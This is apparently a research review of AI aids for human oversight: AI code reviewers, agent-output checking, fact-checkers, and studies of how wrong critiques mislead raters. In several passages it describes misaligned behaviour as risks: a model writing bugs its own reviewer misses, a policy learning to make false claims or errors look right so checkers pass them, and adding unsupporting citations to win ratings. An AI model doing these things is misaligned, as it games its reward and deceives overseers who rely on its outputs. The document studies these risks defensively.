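The experiment counted only known problems, so a new bug that the reviewer found when given more time could not count without another human check. The experiment also left out any bug the earlier reviewer had been unable to find. The results therefore support the claim that a model can cheaply rediscover many known bugs, but they are much weaker evidence of how cheaply it can find the rest.

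Trębacz and colleagues also worry that Codex might learn to write code with problems that its own reviewer misses. They therefore compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in model-written and human-written code, and so far it has been similarly effective on both. However, if the reviewer started commenting less often on Codex's code, this check couldn't show whether Codex was making fewer mistakes or its mistakes had become harder to detect.

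### What newer reviewers still miss

The best recent test of recall is *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They collected 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, and each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the change entered the project, and the rest were found afterwards. The AI reviewers could explore each project and run its code, but were not told that there was a bug.

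Claude Opus 5 described the bug in one of its five top-ranked comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those discovered later. The 64.2% figure is more relevant here because an aid is most useful for errors that people miss.

The reviewers spent 75% of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. Yang and colleagues found a few cases in which running code helped Opus 5 catch a bug that other models missed. In yt-dlp, a video downloader, it ran the changed code on nine archived livestream pages and found that only two produced the required identifier.

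Frontier models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews but described the bug in only 56.2%. They could also be misled by the author's description of the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the change description both stated what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model accepted it. Running the code can reveal such a mistake only if the reviewer doubts the description enough to test it.

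Performance was up to 25.5% lower on another 800 changes from two large company repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The models had never trained on the company code, which may also have made it harder to review.

A reviewer with access to only one repository may lack the evidence to find a bug that involves several systems, such as the one Anthropic describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A change in March 2026 was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once after a user had been away for an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change passed several human and automated reviews as well as automated tests. When Anthropic later gave its review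 tool all the repositories it needed, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates, from a retrospective analysis, that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them would be a considerable gain.

Yang and colleagues measured recall but not false alarms. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both. They gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stronger tests. The models could read the repository and write and run their own tests.

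| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, although the difference for Sonnet could be due to chance. False alarms were fairly rare, with reviewers rejecting correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%) across all models and settings.

True performance may be better than the table suggests, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. Without those 32, there is no longer evidence that high effort beats low effort for any model. Shen and colleagues also develop a tool that uses AI reviewers, although these results do little to promote it.

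### Do people who use these tools miss fewer bugs?

Yang and colleagues estimate that the best AI reviewer and human reviewers would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in their open-source set. They added the half that people had caught to the bugs the AI caught among the rest. This assumes that people would still find all the bugs they had found alone after reading the AI's comments.

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems whether or not they started from GPT-4's review. That review already listed 42% of the problems on average, so the developers who received it added few. A newer, stronger reviewer than GPT-4 would give developers a better list to start from, but they might still search less for problems it leaves out. No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with a 2026 reviewer that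 can explore a project and run code.

Newer workplace studies mostly measure time or preferences. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes an experiment that the developers of an AI review assistant ran with over 200 engineers. The assistant shortened reviews by 23% per change and 40% per line of code, according to *Intuition to Evidence* (2025). Shorter reviews are a benefit only if people still catch the same bugs. A randomised trial in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found that showing reviewers AI-written fixes increased the time they spent looking at a change by 5.5%. Hiding the fixes until a reviewer opened them removed the delay.

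*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred an AI review at the start to a tool they could question as they went along. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may take a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said some people had already begun to rely on the tool this way, though the problem was not yet prominent.

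About 17% of the Django changes that passed the ordinary tests failed the stronger ones. If a reviewer accepts 45% of wrong changes and 91% of correct ones, about 9% of the changes it accepts will still be wrong. A clean review would therefore roughly halve the risk that a change is wrong. That justifies some extra confidence, but it doesn't justify skipping human review of an important change.

Some evidence suggests people are already looking less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers of open-source AI research projects wrote fewer comments per thousand lines as signs of AI automation increased. This could reflect less attention or cleaner code, and the study did not isolate the effect of AI reviewers.

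### Checking what an agent has done

The same difficulty arises when people check AI agents that browse the web and carry out tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, that tested ways of showing people an agent's work.

In one task, an agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong result, most often because the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate.

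The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the kinds of summary, so this comparison is only suggestive. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

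For the last study, the team built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the published averages.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
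| Wrong answers approved | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught errors faster with the new interface but did not catch more of them. Their accuracy rose slightly, but only because they no longer rejected two correct answers. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they approved, which could make them less likely to look again or ask for a second opinion.

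The interface showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported as complete. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand but followed the agent's account, even where it was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that such ticks contributed to the false confidence. A critic that checked the requirements independently could correct some of the wrong ticks, but the study did not test one.

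## Does search help raters check facts in long answers?

Search results can help raters check facts, but the best evidence comes from tests on single sentences. In Google DeepMind's study, raters who saw web results and selected quotations judged difficult sentences more accurately than raters who worked alone, but this benefit disappeared once the raters had practice. Raters who also saw an AI checker's reasoning and verdict tended to follow the checker when it was wrong. No published study appears to have tested whether search evidence helps raters score whole long answers more accurately.

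### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, so automated checkers usually break it into pieces. The checker that Jain and colleagues built for the Google DeepMind study checks one sentence at a time in five steps.

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. Each search returns about five results, with a short extract from each page.
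3. It selects the most relevant quotations from the extracts.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim and gives the claim a verdict.
5. It combines the verdicts. The sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

Suppose the answer is: "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. They have about four times as much as blueberries, and 100 grams cover an adult's needs for the day." The second sentence makes two claims, and the checker first has to work out that "they" means strawberries. If it extracts only the comparison with blueberries and finds a supporting source, it will mark the whole sentence accurate without checking the claim about daily needs.

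If the checker does extract that claim, it may still misread the evidence. Jain and colleagues illustrate their checker's output with three relevant quotations. The first gives an adult's daily need for vitamin C as 40 mg, and the second gives the amount in 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 mg. The third, from a scientific review, gives a usual range of 5 to 50 mg. A checker that compares only the first two figures will approve the claim, but at the low end of the review's range, 100 grams could supply only an eighth of the daily need.

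The researchers' illustration contains a milder version of this mistake. The claim is only that strawberries provide a significant part of the recommended daily amount. The checker's summary uses the 58.8 mg figure, leaves out the range, calls the claim accurate, and gives an overall confidence of 95%. The verdict may well be right, but a rater would discover the conflict only by reading the quotations.

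A separate program confirms that each quotation appears word for word in the search results and that each explanation cites at least one of them. This prevents invented quotations, but it can't establish that a quotation supports the claim or that the website is reliable.

### Earlier checkers and their successors

FActScore, from 2023, split biographies into single facts and checked each one. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the approach to other subjects with the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used GPT-3.5 and Google searches to check each fact in a long answer.

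SAFE also rewrites vague references such as "they" and discards claims that it classes as irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites a criticism that this last step can discard many claims that a search could have checked. A later system, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims and reads the neighbouring sentences for context. *ElementCheck* (2026) explains that another successor, FaStFact, collects longer stretches of each source because short extracts often lack the necessary detail.

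Short extracts are a particular problem for technical answers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on claims from long AI-written research reports. SAFE was right 55.9% of the time, which is worse than the roughly 59% it would have scored by marking every claim as supported. It recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims, because it tended to mark a claim as unsupported when no extract confirmed it directly. The researchers' own checker, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions, scored 83.4% with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1. It cost about $1.16 per claim, and a single report can contain hundreds of claims.

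The true gap may be smaller because the test's answer key may be biased towards the new checker's way of judging evidence. Versions of the checker had proposed corrections to the key, and human experts had accepted some of them.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues used their checker both as a rater and as an aid to human raters. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority verdict became the gold label. The raters in the experiments came from an online recruitment site and had been screened for general competence, but not for fact-checking skill.

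The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It checked each sentence 50 times, and the team discarded outputs with formatting errors, which left about 33 per sentence. The checker's verdict was the most common one among these outputs, and its confidence was the share of outputs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence.

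The checker was more accurate than the raters overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 60.5% of those sentences, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. The team therefore used the raters' verdicts for those 280 sentences and the checker's verdicts for the other 1,638.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
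| Individual raters without help | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters without help | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with unaided raters judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI checker, with raters who saw search results and quotations judging those 280 | 91.3% |

An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the unaided majority vote but contains no explanation of the difference. By either figure, the raters were less accurate than the checker.

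In the fourth row, people judged about 200 of the uncertain sentences correctly, compared with about 169 for the checker. Search results and quotations raised the majority's accuracy on those sentences to 84.5%, adding about 37 correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off and measured the result on the same sentences, so the measured gain from routing is probably a little too high. But routing also beat the checker alone at a range of cut-offs below 74%.

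Routing doesn't catch errors the checker makes with confidence. The figures imply that the checker was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person reviewed, which is more than half of all its errors. If a policy learned in training to write false claims that have convincing support online, the checker could confidently accept them, and those sentences would never reach a rater.

### What should raters see?

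In a second wave, Jain and colleagues compared an unaided group with nine groups that each had a different form of help. The ten groups averaged 72 people, and each person was in only one. One group saw only search results, and another also saw the quotations the checker had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of the checker's evidence and reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. The last group saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts, which the team called debate. All the aided groups read warnings that the information could be misleading.

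The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
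| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate derived from the other two figures in its row. It shows the downside of including reasoning and verdicts. Raters with this fuller output did best when the checker was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. They over-relied on the aid, making mistakes they would have avoided alone, and adding the confidence score did not prevent this. Showing a verdict and confidence score without evidence also caused over-reliance, while the results against showing a verdict alone were inconclusive.

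Raters who saw only search results and quotations improved when the checker was right and were not detectably worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the checker may often find useful sources even when it draws the wrong conclusion from them. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, so selecting the quotations seems to be what helped. Raters did not over-rely on debate, but that may be because they ignored it, since it was twice as long as the next longest form of help.

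The overall gain from quotations is less certain than it looks in the table. Its *p* value was 0.023, but a strict correction for nine comparisons against one baseline would require a value below about 0.006. Every form of help also made raters slower.

The team also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. On sentences the checker got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. It did not stop raters who saw reasoning and verdicts from accepting the checker's mistakes. Among raters who could earn the bonus, those with search results and quotations scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidence may therefore help most when raters would otherwise make little effort.

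### The effect of practice

The 91.3% result came from a separate round with 264 people. Jain and colleagues opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. They compared its results with the unaided ratings from the first wave, when raters had less experience with the task. The two-point gain over unaided routing could therefore reflect the evidence, raters' extra practice or both.

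A third wave suggests that practice accounted for much of the improvement. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, close to the 75.1% that individual raters with evidence had scored in the round that produced the 91.3% figure. Some of this improvement may have occurred because keener or more skilled raters chose to return.

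Search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference. When the uncertain sentences went to practised raters, overall accuracy was 90.3% if the raters worked alone and 90.5% if they saw this evidence. Showing raters the full output, including reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

One plausible reason is that practised raters had become good at finding sources themselves, so the checker's selection added little. The checker had not improved, so we can't tell from the study whether a newer one would find evidence that even practised raters miss. Developers who employ the same raters for months should at least repeat the comparison occasionally, because an aid that helped in the first week may later slow raters down or mislead them.

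### Citations that support nothing

Many chatbots now cite sources in their answers, so the model being rated also supplies evidence to the rater. Its answers can therefore look well supported when they aren't.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by two models with web search. People tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. They then estimated how citations of each kind related to votes, using this formula for the chance that answer A beats answer B:

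*P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s + βd))*

Here *s* is the difference in general strength between the two models, *d* is the difference in the number of citations of one kind, on a normalised scale, and *β* measures how strongly that difference predicts the vote. The estimated *β* was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If the models are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage in either kind of citation raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

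These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. However, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) also found, in randomised experiments on a representative sample of US adults, that reference links increased trust in AI-generated search answers. The increase was about the same whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The experiments measured trust, not whether people could tell true answers from false ones.

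In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Some answers had relevant links, some had links taken at random from earlier participants' questions, and some had none. Even random links increased trust, though less than relevant ones. People checked a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and the study defined checking as hovering over a citation to see its address. When people checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without links, though there were few such cases.

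A model trained on such ratings could earn higher ones by adding links, whether or not they support the text. A tool for raters could counter this by showing the passage that is supposed to support each claim, or by flagging when the cited page has no such passage.

People seem to read evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could open two evidence passages in the same window, one click away. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis with further results from the experiment, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three opened none. Participants used the passages less when the system also gave a written explanation. The researchers hid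 the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each one was, so an aid should probably show where a quotation comes from.

Showing raters quotations will not help if the quotations are misleading. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) argues, without data, that advanced models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, true or false. This risk is a reason to have a separate checker search for contrary evidence instead of relying on sources the policy has chosen.

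### From single sentences to long answers

Jain and colleagues showed raters Gemini's whole answer but chose the sentence for them to judge. The researchers worked with sentences because reliable gold labels were easier to collect for them. Someone rating a long answer also has to choose which statements to check and decide how much each error matters. They must notice when two sentences conflict and when information is missing, which leaves no sentence to look up. The study does not show whether search results help with these tasks.

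Small error rates per sentence also compound over a long answer. If verdicts on different sentences were independent, a process that is right on 87.7% of sentences would get all ten sentences of an answer right only 27% of the time, and one that is right on 91.3% would do so 40% of the time. Errors within one answer are probably related, so these figures are rough. Checking is also slow. Raters in the third wave averaged 13 sentences an hour. At that rate, a 30-sentence answer would take more than two hours to check in full.

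Early evidence suggests that short passages work less well when an answer draws on several parts of a text. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check details that an AI system had extracted from science articles. Some had the full article, and others had only the three most relevant paragraphs. The paragraphs cut the average time per correct judgement from 46 to 33 seconds, with no significant loss of accuracy overall. When the answers were lists or summaries, people with only the paragraphs rejected more of them and were somewhat less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). A third group, which saw a model's explanation instead, missed more wrong answers than either of the other groups.

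The closest evidence on long, technical answers comes from the AI-written research reports in Huang and colleagues' study. PhD-level specialists judged selected claims from reports on their own subjects. These included 143 test claims with known labels, 120 of which contained a deliberate error. The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the test claims, so they missed at least 33 of the errors.

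The specialists then went through three rounds of review. In each round, an AI agent presented evidence and reasoning wherever it disagreed with the current verdict, and the specialist decided whether to change it. Accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In a breakdown that matches the first round, the agent led specialists to correct 32 wrong verdicts and abandon 4 right ones. They kept another 19 correct verdicts that the agent had disputed.

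These specialists saw the AI's conclusions and were seldom misled, unlike the raters in Jain and colleagues' study. They knew the subject and had already reached a verdict. The agent was also more accurate than they were, whereas Jain and colleagues' checker was less accurate than the raters on the uncertain sentences. The specialists grew more familiar with the reports with each round. Because no group reviewed its verdicts without the agents, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the evidence and how much from a second look.

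## Can a wrong critic lead a rater to the wrong verdict?

Yes, a wrong critic can mislead a rater. In most experiments that compared wrong model advice with no advice, the wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 7 to 18 percentage points. Most of this evidence comes from quiz questions and factual claims, because few researchers have tested deliberately misleading critiques. An aid can still be worth having if it is right often enough, and a simple rule gives how often that is.

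### Four ways a critic can mislead

Suppose a function should convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but converts them to base 8. Tufano and colleagues planted this bug in their code review experiment, and GPT-4 missed it. A critic could mislead a rater about such a function in four ways:

- Inventing a flaw: the function is actually correct, but the critic claims that it fails on zero, and the rater lowers its score.
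- Silence: the critic reports nothing wrong with the faulty function, and the rater assumes that it is sound.
- Distraction: the critic comments on variable names and missing documentation, and the rater never checks the base.
- Defending an error: the critic, or the policy itself, explains convincingly why the conversion is right, and the rater approves it.

Researchers have measured how often people accept wrong advice, but most experiments combine invented flaws with defended errors. There is much less evidence on silence and distraction. The best comes from a study by Tufano and colleagues, in which developers found no more planted problems when they started from a GPT-4 review than when they worked alone. GPT-4's review had missed over half of those problems. The 24 reviews that developers wrote alone covered 484 different lines, compared with 371 for the 24 that started from GPT-4's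 comments. Many of those comments were minor. On a three-point severity scale, two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional issues 1.6 on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems.

The reviews these developers saw omitted serious bugs and included minor comments, so the experiment can't show which did more harm. Giving another group the same reviews without the minor comments would have helped separate the two effects. The developers were about as confident with GPT-4's review as without it (3.7 and 3.5 out of 5), which is weak evidence against the idea that people are reassured when a review doesn't mention a bug. Translation raters also caught the errors an AI system had left unmarked about as often with its markings as without them.

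### When the explanation is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. The crowdworkers were split into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. Some saw ten passages that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia. Others saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which was given the same passages and was right about 78% of the claims. A "two-sided" group saw one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false.

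| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When GPT-3.5's explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The last two columns split the claims by whether the ordinary, one-sided explanation was right. This split applies even to groups that did not see the explanation. Figures given with "about" are estimates from those columns.

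On average, explanations seemed as good as passages, and people took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations instead of 2.5 with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. Showing the passages alongside the wrong explanation did not significantly help.

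When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation gave details that supported a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, after saying the claim was false. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, so people would have this clue less often.

The two-sided version largely prevented over-reliance, but it made people less accurate when the ordinary explanation was right. They had to choose between two arguments, and GPT-3.5 could argue well for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. GPT-3.5 correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he was third when arguing for it. Given the accuracies in the table, two-sided explanations beat ordinary ones only if the ordinary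 ones are right less than 60% of the time.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off with GPT-4. Some of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

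### Experts and planted wrong scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI judge gives a wrong score. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. For each quality, they then saw the AI judge's score and reasons, marked how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. After they excluded unclear cases, 26 planted errors remained, 17 too harsh and 9 too generous. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors.

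The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, where catching one meant rating their agreement 1 or 2 out of 5. They caught 40% of the harsh scores, which resemble a critic inventing flaws, and 51% of the generous ones, which resemble a critic defending errors. They also rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores. If 10 of every 100 AI scores were wrong, experts with these rates would reject more correct scores (about 9) than wrong ones (about 4).

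The experts changed their own rating in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad score without changing their rating. That may be right, because an expert whose first rating was accurate has no reason to change it. The low rate of change also limits the harm, since planted scores can have misled the experts in at most about a fifth of the cases where they appeared.

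But raters who are reluctant to change a rating can also disregard a correct criticism. The AI flagged an error in a video about cell division, where the narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

Catching errors may be harder in ordinary rating work, because the researchers left out planted errors that could be caught only with knowledge from outside the video, and the experts had chosen a rating before they saw the AI's. One researcher also set the gold labels after reading the AI's comments, although catch rates were similar when the team used the experts' own first ratings instead.

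### Advisers that argue for the wrong answer

Other researchers have instructed models to mislead people. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took it alone. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and the wrong answer on the rest. People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. Those who chatted with Claude were right 82.4% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people were right 75.3% of the time alone, 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

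With each successive question in the quiz, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude to a wrong answer.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In its third experiment, about half of the 420 students discussed four reasoning questions with an assistant, and the others saw only a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer to each question. For each student, the assistant was right on all four questions or wrong on all four. Some students in both groups learned the correct answer after each question. The students had earlier answered a fifth question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, but the assistant always favoured the wrong answer to it. The table gives the share who switched to that wrong answer.

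| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. This result is more relevant to raters, who usually judge answers without a gold label and so don't find out whether the critic was right. A written critique gives reasons but doesn't reply to objections, so it is probably more persuasive than a hint and less persuasive than a conversation.

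In an earlier experiment without feedback, students reported that an always-wrong assistant made more mistakes than an always-right one. On the questions where they were least sure of their own answer, they still followed the two about equally often (89% and 90%). Like the experts in the EduPanel study, they seemed to notice problems without acting on them, but here their failure to act did harm.

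Experience only partly protects raters from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Without a figure for readers working without suggestions, it is unclear how much the wrong ones lowered accuracy.

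Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed public data from experiments in which people answered before and after seeing advice. When an AI system was wrong about skin conditions, the accuracy of 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology fell from 51.0% to 43.9% after they saw its advice. Among 244 non-experts judging art, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0% after wrong advice. The non-experts who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the AI was right, so their resistance was probably due in part to a general distrust of the AI.

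### How often must an aid be right?

Let *q* be the share of cases in which the aid is right. An aid improves accuracy only if

*q × gain when right > (1 − q) × loss when wrong*

The gain is how much a right aid raises the rater's accuracy, and the loss is how much a wrong one lowers it. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

*q > loss ÷ (gain + loss)*

A hypothetical rater is right 70% of the time alone, 86% when the aid is right and 45% when it is wrong. The gain is 16 points and the loss is 25, so the aid improves accuracy overall only if *q*, the share of cases where it is right, exceeds 25 ÷ (16 + 25), or 61%. Accuracy rises to 77.8% if the aid is right 80% of the time, but falls to 65.5% if it is right only half the time.

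The published experiments give different break-even points:

| Aid and alternative | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with no help | 12.2 | 15.1 | 55% |
| Conversation with DeepSeek v3, compared with no help | 8.3 | 17.5 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 explanation, compared with no help | 26 | 14 | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 explanation, compared with retrieved passages | 8 | 19 | 70% |

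The last two rows show that how accurate the explanations had to be depends on what they are compared with. They had to be right only 35% of the time to beat no help, but 70% of the time to beat the passages. They were right 78% of the time, so the rule predicts an advantage of about two points over the passages. Si and colleagues measured a one-point advantage that was not statistically significant. Developers who test a critic only against unaided raters may therefore adopt it when a simpler aid would work as well and do less damage when it fails.

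Measuring the harm from wrong advice requires knowing how well people do on the same cases without it, because those cases may be hard anyway. In one of the experiments Liu reanalysed, on the cases where the advice was wrong, people planning trips made the right decision 47.3% of the time before they saw it and 45.7% of the time after, a drop of only 1.6 percentage points.

The rule treats all errors as equally harmful. If a wrong approval does more harm in training than a wrong rejection, developers need to calculate separately for flawed and sound answers. A critique may also mix true and false comments, so classifying it by whether it supports the right verdict is better. By this definition, a critic that finds nothing wrong with a flawed answer is a wrong aid, even though it makes no false statement.

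### Measuring *q* on the answers that matter

A critic's average accuracy can be misleading if the critic fails on the same answers as the rater. Suppose 80 of every 100 answers are ordinary, and the critic is right on 95% of them. The other 20 come from a policy that has learned to make errors look right, and the critic is right on only 45% of those. Its overall *q* is 85%, well above the break-even point of 61%. With the gain and loss from the earlier example, the critic raises accuracy by about 14 points on the ordinary answers and lowers it by almost 7 on the other 20.

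A test of all 100 answers would show an improvement of nearly 10 points, and the developer would probably adopt the critic. But the ratings would be less accurate on the answers that most need correcting in training. Raters would catch fewer of those errors, so the policy would have more opportunity to learn them.

The critic and the policy may fail on the same questions because they are versions of the same model, learned from similar data, or depend on the same incomplete evidence. In Si and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's explanations were right for 80.4% of claims when the retrieved passages contained all the necessary evidence, but only 67.6% when they did not. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was also much less accurate on sentences where its confidence was low, and raters who saw its full reasoning over-relied on it for those sentences.

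The critic's accuracy can also change after developers test it. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, the quality of the AI's advice dropped from 80% to 20% partway through. The share of good moves people made fell from 69.6% to 20.8% over the next five trials, then recovered only to 32.8% over the following five. A critic's *q* could fall similarly during training, though probably more gradually, as the policy makes more of the errors that the critic misses. Developers would need to keep measuring *q* on the policy's latest answers.

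The gold labels for these measurements should come from people who have not seen the critic's output. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts, and some of them saw a model's suggested labels. Those annotators moved towards the suggestions, and the model scored much higher when judged against their labels. A critic tested against such labels would seem more accurate than it was.

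Raters who share a critic can also make similar errors. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, showed four people the same AI critique of a research paper, and the four scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This example covers only one reviewed paper, so it only illustrates the possibility. If a shared critique is wrong, a majority vote will not remove the error, and the reward model may learn it.

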